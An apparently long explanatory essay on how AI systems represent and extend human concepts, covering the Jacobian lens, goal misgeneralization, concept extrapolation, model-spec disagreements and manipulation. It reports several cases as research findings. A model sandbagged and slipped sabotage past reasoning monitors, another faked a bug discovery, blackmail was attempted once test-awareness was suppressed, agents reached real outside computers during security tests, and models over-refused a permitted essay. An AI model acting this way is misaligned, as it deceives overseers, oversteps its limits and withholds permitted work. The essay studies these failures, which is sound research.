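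They calculated how much a small change in *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* changes the final layer at that position and every later position *t′*. They then averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h_ℓ*,*t*.

Multiplying *h* by *J_ℓ* and then applying the model's own step for turning its final layer into word scores produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging separates the model's general readiness to mention something from how the model is using it in one text.

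In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else in *h* alone, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

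Other parts of *h* might work as well as the part with words. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues identified each hidden concept by a separate method and split its representation into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part with words usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from acting through the part with words, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

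Some tasks didn't depend on the words the lens showed. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about as often in both tasks, but the model used it only to answer the question about authors.

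They also removed the ten strongest of these word directions at every position over a range of layers. The model could still classify sentences and pick answers out of a text about as well as before, but with the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. It also did worse at translating and writing sonnets than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

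These experiments are good evidence that much of the flexible reasoning in these models uses concepts that have words, but they don't show that all of it does. The lens can find only concepts that a single token names, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and may miss a concept that has no name. Swapping number words often failed, and the researchers can't tell whether the model calculates without such concepts or represents numbers in a way that doesn't match the words. They also couldn't make sense of some of the word lists. Most of the tests used questions whose hidden step has an obvious name, like "spider", and the method should work best on those questions.

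A model can also use a word without having the human concept it stands for. The lens labels a direction "honest" because the direction tends to make the model output that word. A model with Carlsmith's "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty only in unusual cases, would output the same word nearly every time, so the lens would give the same reading.

The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain makes information conscious by making it available to many processes at once. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the separate question of whether Claude is conscious. They exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team, which changed its report partly in response.

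### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it got some acts of sabotage past them. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of a "substantial decrease". OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less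 often than Sol overall.

This isn't evidence that Astra uses alien concepts. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and a model may represent a thought in a human way even if it leaves that thought out of its written reasoning. The Jacobian lens is designed to find such unwritten thoughts, but Gurnee and colleagues report results for Claude models, not for Astra. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that makes its internal traces less legible. OpenAI does not mention this in its overview. If the report is right, written reasoning may reveal a smaller share of what such models do, and methods for examining their internals will matter more.

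### Agreement on new cases

The studies above involve familiar things that people agree about, such as robins, countries and spiders. None of them compares how people and a model would extend a concept to a kind of case that is new to both. A model can match people perfectly on familiar cases and still have learned something else. The game-playing agent, for example, learned to run to the wall instead of the coin, because the coin had always been next to the wall.

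Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. If part of a system responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it may represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it may correctly represent "horse, or cow on a dark night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that methods based on correlation, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, can't determine which. Similarly, a direction that has responded to honest statements in every test so far might represent honesty, or it might represent "honest, or misleading in a way the tests never included".

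A direct test would need cases that people can judge confidently but that the model could not have learned about from its training text. Such cases are hard to find. Language models have been trained on many of the odd cases philosophers have published, so a human-like answer about the stopped clock may only show that the model is reproducing published discussion. Researchers could invent new cases, but the ones that matter most depend on abilities people don't have, such as predicting a patient's choice from the wording, and people may not be confident about those.

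### Having a concept and acting on it

A model may also represent honesty as we do and still decide on other grounds. In a safety test that Gurnee and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in the code it had to examine, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" the whole time the model was going back and forth about whether to do this, so it evidently had the concept it needed to recognize what it was doing when it chose to go ahead.

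The lens gave a similar result for the model's own preferences. When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with the option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap rather than improving animal welfare, the lens showed a strong "BUT". The model still went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

A model's good behaviour can also come partly from suspecting a test, rather than only from the ethical concepts people hope for. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail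 is wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether a concept of honesty governs a model's decisions. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections that drew on Anthropic's constitution. They never trained it on better behaviour in the tasks themselves. When the trained model then worked without interruption, words such as "honest" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens, and the model behaved more honestly.

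In one evaluation, the model was asked for a progress report on each of 27 long records in which an agent had failed to find a bug and made one up. The training lowered the average dishonesty of these reports from 0.25 to 0.07, as graded from 0 to 1 by another language model. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22 but made no difference to the untrained model, so most of the improvement depended on these concepts.

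On 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions told it to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised it to 0.23, which undid only about half of the improvement. Removing them also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, which suggests that these concepts had already been reducing that model's deception a little. Concepts of honesty therefore influenced the model's behavior. But the dishonesty in both evaluations was obvious, such as reporting an invented bug as real, and a rough concept of honesty is enough to rule that out.

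## How new information and new options leave a concept's application open

People have often judged lies such as reporting a made-up bug. But when a decision is unlike anything people have judged, past cases may not settle how to judge it, even for a system that learned from all of them correctly. An AI system is likely to face such decisions because it may have options nobody has imagined, know far more than people do about what each option would lead to, and act faster and on a larger scale than any person can.

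### New options, more foresight, larger scale

Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, imagines an AI system that runs a company and has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions to raise the share price. He assumes it avoids crude failures such as hacking the stock ticker. The system has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes for good. But, as the system had planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them prestige, listen well and manage their social media accounts superbly.

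It is hard to say whether the system served the shareholders. Armstrong points out that part of the question is merely unexpected. Someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the lost shares. Whether anyone should make such bears is harder to answer, because few people have thought about it. People would have to reason by analogy with pets, medical uses of human tissue, or masters and servants. Armstrong says he could decide either way, depending on the circumstances, and would first want to know what the bears can feel.

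More foresight raises questions even about ordinary actions. In the same essay, a superintelligent system is choosing what kind of company to set up. It can predict that the cheapest version would employ someone who will use the salary to start making the bears. Avoiding that person would cost extra. A human employer who hired him would have done nothing wrong, since she could not have known. The system can predict this effect and thousands of other ways its company will change what people do. Our concept of responsibility depends heavily on what someone could have foreseen, and it developed among people who could foresee very little.

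Scale can matter even when each act is familiar. A police officer who notices a car outside a clinic has not invaded the driver's privacy. But a system's ten-year record of every car on every street would reveal who was ill, who was having an affair and who went to which political meetings, even if each observation was as innocent as the officer's. When watching people took effort, nobody had to decide how many innocent observations add up to an invasion of privacy. Speed makes the problem worse, because people normally argue about a new practice while it is still spreading, and a fast system may finish before they have had that argument.

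### Humans who work for ants

Examples like the teddy bears are limited because a human thought of them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, tries to get around this limit with an analogy. He supposes that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests, and he writes seven short memoirs by humans who are aligned in different ways. He leaves aside how ants could have done this and whether the humans ought to be free. By "aligned" he means that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what we would consider good care of ants.

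The humans in the first memoir build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and feel deeply satisfied whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans. Conitzer stresses that the ants could not have seen this coming and could not understand it even afterwards. He contrasts this with the usual stories about AI systems that turn everything into paperclips, where people can see in hindsight that they should have expected it.

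The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises, and in each of them a fungus destroys many colonies. In one, the humans may study whatever they like but help only in the old ways, so they identify the fungus and do nothing about it. In another, they may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection. Conitzer compares this to "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that answer questions without acting in the world. In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on their theories as long as the ants can recognize the action. They can turn an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, because that is far beyond what an ant could understand.

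In the sixth memoir, some of the ants' concepts are sacred and everything else is open to change. The humans fill Mars and many other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, but they never move an ant into space, because that would violate the concept of the Ant Hill. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. The seventh memoir removes this restriction too. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, after some controversy, that certain ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly.

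The memoirs describe a dilemma. If the humans keep to the ants' concepts, the ants lose most of the benefit of having humans, including a cure for the fungus. If the humans go beyond those concepts, they can no longer use them to decide what to do. The Council's question may have no answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The Council could fall back on giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but Conitzer observes that this would follow the humans' own theory of what is good for ants.

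The dilemma is probably less severe for people than for ants, because people can often judge an unfamiliar method by a familiar result, which the ants in the story can't do. A patient can agree to take an antifungal drug without knowing how it works, because she understands that it will probably cure her and can tell whether it did. This helps most when a new option serves something people already want, such as health, and much less when the option itself leaves them unsure what to want, as near-light-speed travel does for the ants.

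Conitzer also asks whether people who work on alignment have such a large gap in mind, and he offers five possible reasons to expect a smaller one. First, AI may not get much further than people. It might understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute to its decisions with effort and help. He is sceptical of this, because humans appeared only recently and are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and because quantum physics still defies our intuition after a century. Second, AI may far exceed us only in special respects, such as speed, scale or engineering, which he finds more realistic. Third, it might imitate people very well with little real understanding and still be dangerous. Fourth, it might not be superintelligent but be able to build something that is. People would then want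 to stop it or get its help, although it would understand about as little as they do. Fifth, it might surpass us intellectually without knowing what it is like to be human, so people would still have something to tell it.

He adds that some of the restricted arrangements may not be so bad, and that people could settle for one if they acknowledge what they are giving up. A smaller gap would make hard cases easier to discuss with a system, but it would not remove them. A single special ability, predicting what a patient will choose, is enough to give the medical adviser a case that our concept of honest advice does not settle.

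### Four rules for one coin

The same kind of gap appears in a simple video game, without superintelligence. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

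Suppose the agent describes each place by two yes-or-no features, whether it has a coin and whether it is at the end wall. That allows four descriptions, but training covered only two of them, the coin at the wall, which earned a reward, and places with neither, which did not. Four rules fit this experience equally well:

| Rule | Coin at the wall | Neither | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
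| Go to the coin | yes | no | yes | no |
| Go to the wall | yes | no | no | yes |
| Go where there are both | yes | no | no | no |
| Go where there is either | yes | no | yes | yes |

The count of possible concepts for "sandwich" worked the same way. In general, *n* yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ descriptions. If past cases have settled whether the concept applies to *m* of these, it could still apply or not apply to each of the other 2ⁿ − *m*, so 2^(2ⁿ − *m*) rules fit the past cases. For the coin, *n* and *m* are both 2, which gives 2² = 4.

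The formula also shows why knowing more can make a concept's application less certain. Suppose the agent learns to notice a third feature, such as whether an enemy guards the place, and no enemy guarded either of the two kinds of place it saw in training. The past cases still settle only two descriptions, but there are now eight, so the number of rules that fit rises from 4 to 2⁶ = 64. A fourth feature that never varied in training raises it to 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The number grows because the agent describes the same past cases in more detail. An AI system that draws many more distinctions than people do will therefore face more open questions than they do, even if it learned from the same judgments.

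When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. They still dodged enemies and obstacles well. The researchers call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

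Even this behaviour did not show exactly what the agents had learned. An agent that heads for the wall and one that moves right look the same in most levels, and it took further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description. The table above omits that rule because it uses only the two features a person would probably think of.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the problem of new options. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether its developers cared about colour or shape. The training didn't distinguish between the two, and the developers might not have decided which mattered.

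A system may also treat a means as an end. In one game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

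These small agents played simple games and had no other knowledge of what coins or keys are for. A language model that has read millions of sentences about coins would probably guess correctly what CoinRun's designers wanted. But the formula applies to any learner, and background knowledge helps only where people have already written something relevant.

### Features that come apart

Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the wall deliberately, but features that usually occur together can also separate without an experimenter. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP), Armstrong says that model splintering occurs when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. People once defined death as the heart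 stopping, which was easy to check and always went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medical advances then made it possible for someone whose heart had stopped to be up and about the next day, so a police AI that kept the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

In response, people generally defined death as brain death. If doctors one day learn to rebuild a brain, people will have to change the definition again. Franklin and colleagues think that nearly all human concepts are like this, because each refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. They make an exception only for concepts that people can define mathematically.

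In Armstrong's formal version, a score in the system's new model continues the old score if both give the same result in every situation the old model covered. Many scores always meet this condition, just as many rules always fit past cases, so he counts only those that are reasonably simple and natural. The goal splinters if several of these give different results in situations that can now occur. For a system told to prevent deaths, "keep hearts beating" and "keep brains working" both continue the old goal, but they give different results for a patient on the operating table. Armstrong admits that his definition depends heavily on words such as "simple" and "natural".

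Often a concept has only one plausible successor. A repainted car is still a car, and physicists' concept of energy after relativity clearly continues the earlier one. But the everyday idea that "it feels hot today" has at least two successors. One is the physicist's concept of temperature, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the other concerns how our nerves and brains produce the feeling of heat. Armstrong warns that physics may make the move from old concepts to new ones look tidier than it is, because people forget the alternatives they discarded.

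A concept can splinter when the world changes or when people describe the world better. Surgeons made it possible for a heart to stop without the person dying, and this new option separated features of death that used to occur together. With heat, the weather stayed the same, but people learned to distinguish two things they had treated as one. AI systems are likely to cause both kinds of change, often together. For example, the computers an agent can reach in a security test are normally all part of the test, but in several incidents in 2026, agents reached real organizations' computers and treated those as part of the test too.

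### Gold, emeralds and sums

Philosophers noticed long before machine learning that a concept's past use leaves open how it applies to some new cases. In 1945, Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the fact that no definition of an empirical concept covers every possible case. For example, chemists might find a substance that passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. The old definition would not settle whether the substance was gold. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "bald", because people already disagree about who is bald, but nobody has trouble applying "gold" until such a substance turns up.

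Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two statements imply different colors for emeralds that no one examines before the date. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the lack of a date in our definition doesn't show that "green" is simpler. Goodman's answer was that we rely on "green" because people have long used it successfully to make predictions.

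Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, extended the doubt to mathematics. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both operations, so they don't determine whether by "plus" she meant addition, which makes 68 plus 57 equal 125, or quus, which makes it 5. She can't settle this by recalling a rule she gave herself, because the words of that rule could also be interpreted in more than one way. If Kripke's argument works, past use alone doesn't fix even the mathematical concepts that Franklin and colleagues exempt. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, we call an answer right when it agrees with the answers the rest of a community gives.

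This puzzle causes no practical trouble for addition, because everyone gives the same answer to 68 plus 57. But people have not yet developed a shared way of applying their concepts to semi-sentient teddy bears.

### What narrows the choice

People rarely feel unsure which of thousands of possible rules to apply. They prefer simple rules, consider what a concept is for, and look at more cases. All three help, but they help less with decisions no human has faced.

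Simplicity rules out quus and grue for anyone who thinks roughly as we do. However, what is simple for a machine may not be simple for us. Langosco and colleagues think their agents learned to move right because this was easier to learn than going to the coin. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar danger for a classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow and foxes on grass. The simplest way to separate them may be to tell white from green, in which case the classifier fails when the animals change places. In a real case, a program that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat them, so it was useless for finding patients who still needed treatment.

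A concept's purposes are a better guide where people share them. We use the concept of death to decide when to stop treatment, hold a funeral or open a murder inquiry. All of these depend on whether the person can be revived, which is a good reason to prefer brain death to a stopped heart as the criterion. But a concept's purposes can conflict once new options appear. Suppose someone has paid to have his body frozen in the hope of being revived one day. His children need to know who owns the house, which is a reason to call him dead, while his own wishes are a reason to treat him as a patient. Privacy also has several purposes, and a record of every parked car might serve some and defeat others.

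More training cases can help a great deal, and sometimes only a few are needed. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with cheese in the corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region containing the cheese was quite large. So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

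Unlabelled cases can help a system find out what its labels leave open. Armstrong describes a system that learns from pictures in which a zero sits above another zero, labelled "zero", or a one sits above another one, labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be a feature. If the system then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can work out that the top and bottom digits may differ, and that it needs information about which one determines the label. The new pictures don't provide that information, so somebody has to say what the labels were meant to describe.

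New options pose a harder problem than the coin in CoinRun, whose designers knew what they wanted and could have said so. In the teddy bear case, the people whose judgment would settle the question have not formed one, so there is no judgment to collect yet. Armstrong has proposed ways for systems to generate several candidate readings of a goal and act cautiously when these conflict, but someone must still choose between the readings.

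History shows that people can make such choices well. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from the American Declaration of Independence, which says that "all men are created equal", to votes for women. He acknowledges that the result seems to contradict what the writers intended, but he sees a fairly straight line between the two. That line is easier to see now than it would have been in 1776. A learner with access only to the writers' own judgments would have found strong evidence that "men" excluded women and the people whom some of the writers enslaved. Later generations gave more weight to the principle than to those judgments. The earlier cases did not require this, and most people today are very glad that it happened.

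### No correct answer, but a preferred one

Carlsmith finds it plausible that, in many such cases, no extension is objectively correct but people still care which one a system chooses. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that people don't understand very well how they themselves choose in these cases, and that their way of choosing is complicated and depends on facts about human beings that could have been different.

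The combination of these conditions makes the problem hard. If there were no correct answer and nobody cared, a system could choose at random. If people cared but knew exactly how they extend their concepts, developers could write the method down. If people could not describe the method but it was simple, or followed from reason alone, a sufficiently intelligent system could work it out from a few examples. When none of these is possible, the system has to learn the method from people in all its detail. Carlsmith compares this to acculturating someone into particular habits of thought, rather than teaching them science or mathematics.

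The claim that there may be no correct answer is the most disputed of the four. Conitzer considers what would follow if moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks, were true. A superintelligent system would then be more likely than we are to discover those facts, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he adds in a footnote the disturbing possibility that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Anyone who would object to that cares about something besides the correct answer, so Carlsmith's second point would matter even if his first were wrong.

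Because so much depends on questions like this, Conitzer suggests that aligning superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete" in computer science. When researchers learn that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for a fast and fully general solution, but they still find methods that work reasonably well in practice. He hopes for something similar for alignment.

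The human way of extending concepts may also be less definite than Carlsmith's term "human-like philosophy" suggests. Armstrong notes that people's verdicts on the teddy bears could depend on how they heard the story and which analogy came to mind first. The same person might accept the bears after thinking of a beloved dog but reject them after thinking of a trade in human organs. Armstrong takes some comfort that people's verdicts on new cases are at least not stupid. Hardly anyone, for example, would conclude that hacking the stock ticker was the moral thing to do. That is a reason to expect people to avoid the worst extensions of a concept, even if chance helps determine which of the others they choose. But Armstrong also thinks humans are much more likely than AI systems to end up endorsing something actively evil, which makes this less reassuring.

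### Models that share written principles

Developers try to make a model's behavior more predictable by writing down how they want it to behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far such documents settle hard cases. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, picked 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests.

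Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, or how widely they spread. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in more than 70,000.

The twelve models did not all have the same instructions, so the five that OpenAI had trained to follow its published specification offer a more revealing comparison. Three models, one of which was also among the five, judged whether the answers complied with the specification. They found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of a random sample of the scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with each other. If several quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. For instance,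 under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid contributing to harm. When a request could serve either research or an attack, a model breaks the second principle by helping and the first by refusing.

The judges also often disagreed with each other, even though each had the entire specification and the same answer. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. But they flagged about 40% of answers, so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the principles rather than from carelessness.

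The researchers designed the scenarios to force conflicts, so these figures don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use, and newer models may agree more. The study also didn't compare the models with human judges, who might have done no better. Models can also agree on a wrong reading. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues think the specification, which allows any point of view, required them to write it.

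The results do show that written principles leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, even when the values involved are familiar. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that much of this judgment is exercised during training, when the people or algorithms that rank a model's answers have to decide what to do if principles conflict or give too little guidance. Their choices help determine how the model applies its concepts to new cases, even if no one wrote those choices down.

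One case that divided the judges concerned honesty. A parent planning to homeschool her children asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare them for college. The model wrote a detailed curriculum that contained nothing false, and OpenAI's o3 judged that it therefore complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate.

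## Honesty and manipulation when the AI can predict its listener

The two models that judged the homeschool curriculum disagreed about whether an omission can count as inaccuracy when every sentence is true. Everyday language has separate words for several ways of influencing someone, and people don't judge them all alike.

A surgeon who wants a patient with a tumour to choose an operation could influence him in several ways. She lies if she tells him that nobody dies from the operation. She misleads him with a true statement if she says she has never lost a patient on the operating table, knowing that several died in the weeks afterwards. If she never mentions radiation, she withholds something he needs to know. She might also tell him everything and then dwell on how his children will feel if he turns down his best chance, which many people would call manipulation. Whether she lied can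 be checked by comparing what she said with what she knew. Misleading also depends on what the listener comes to believe, and withholding on what the speaker ought to have told him, but manipulation is harder to define.

### What counts as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to persuade Tonya with reasons to do what he wants. He could now charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, play on her fears, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, though few require a lie. Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is, but they usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to consider, and from coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative.

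Some say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can still think while he nags her. If it means any influence that isn't rational, it covers far too much, including dressing well for a job interview. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation more exactly, as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. People rarely notice the effects of wording, so the definition fits those well, but it fits badly with nagging and guilt trips, which people nearly always notice. A defender could reply that an open guilt trip is either irresistible, and so a kind of coercion, or resistible, in which case the target has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply saves the definition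 but excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

Others describe manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much goes to something that hardly matters. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. But a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't have to trick anybody, so a third group of philosophers describes manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Their standard example is a doctor who lets it show that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers more examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

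These accounts lead to different conclusions about the medical adviser, which can predict what the man will choose after hearing each true wording. If it picks a wording because that wording leads to surgery and doesn't tell him, its influence is covert and exploits a weakness, so Susser and colleagues' definition seems to apply. It puts no pressure on him. Whether it tricks him depends on whether the wording makes him pay too much or too little attention to the early deaths, but he is the one who has to decide how much a one-in-ten chance of dying within a month should matter.

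According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a doctor's choice of wording can be manipulative even though she has to use some wording. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that merely choosing a wording can't be manipulation when some choice is unavoidable. The entry gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes the opportunity to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

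The answer works against a human doctor who exploits wording, because Jones could have stood still and let the crowd push him about. But suppose Jones could foresee, for every way of standing, which passenger would miss the interview. Then even by standing still, he would knowingly make a particular person late. He would still be wrong to pick his rival out of self-interest, but he could no longer use the rule "don't bump anyone on purpose" to decide where to stand. The adviser is in the same position because it can predict how each wording will affect its listener.

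### A prosecutor who hides nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far a speaker can steer a listener without saying anything false. In its example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

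Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 because each is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions by using a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants but clears only 40 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so each has a 0.5 probability of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

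| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent, knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, and reasons perfectly. The last column shows what she loses by his choice of test. She gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the test.

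Truthful reporting limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get. Suppose a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, where *t* is larger than *p*. If she convicts a share *c* of all defendants, at least *t* × *c* of all defendants must be both guilty and convicted. That can't be more than *p*, so *c* ≤ *p*/*t*. In this example, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, so she convicts at most 60% of defendants. But the conviction rate can be anywhere from 0 to 60% with the prosecutor telling the truth every time, so requiring him to say only true things does not determine how far he steers the outcome.

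The result depends on strong assumptions. The prosecutor alone controls what information exists, so no unexpected witness can come forward. He commits to a test and can't distort its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting him withhold results wouldn't change the outcome, provided the judge knows which test he ran and can verify what he reports. The judge convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. A speaker who is less able to commit can gain no more than this prosecutor does, so the 60% is a ceiling.

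He also has to know how probable guilt must be for the judge to convict. If he believes she requires 0.5 when she really requires 0.6, his test raises the probability of guilt only to 0.5 and she acquits everyone. Robertson reaches a similar conclusion about a judge to whom a wrongful conviction matters more than a just verdict. The prosecutor gains even if her aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, but not if he underestimates it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) instead considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and so needs a test that works whatever the true rate is. A speaker who can predict his listener well doesn't have to allow for such mistakes.

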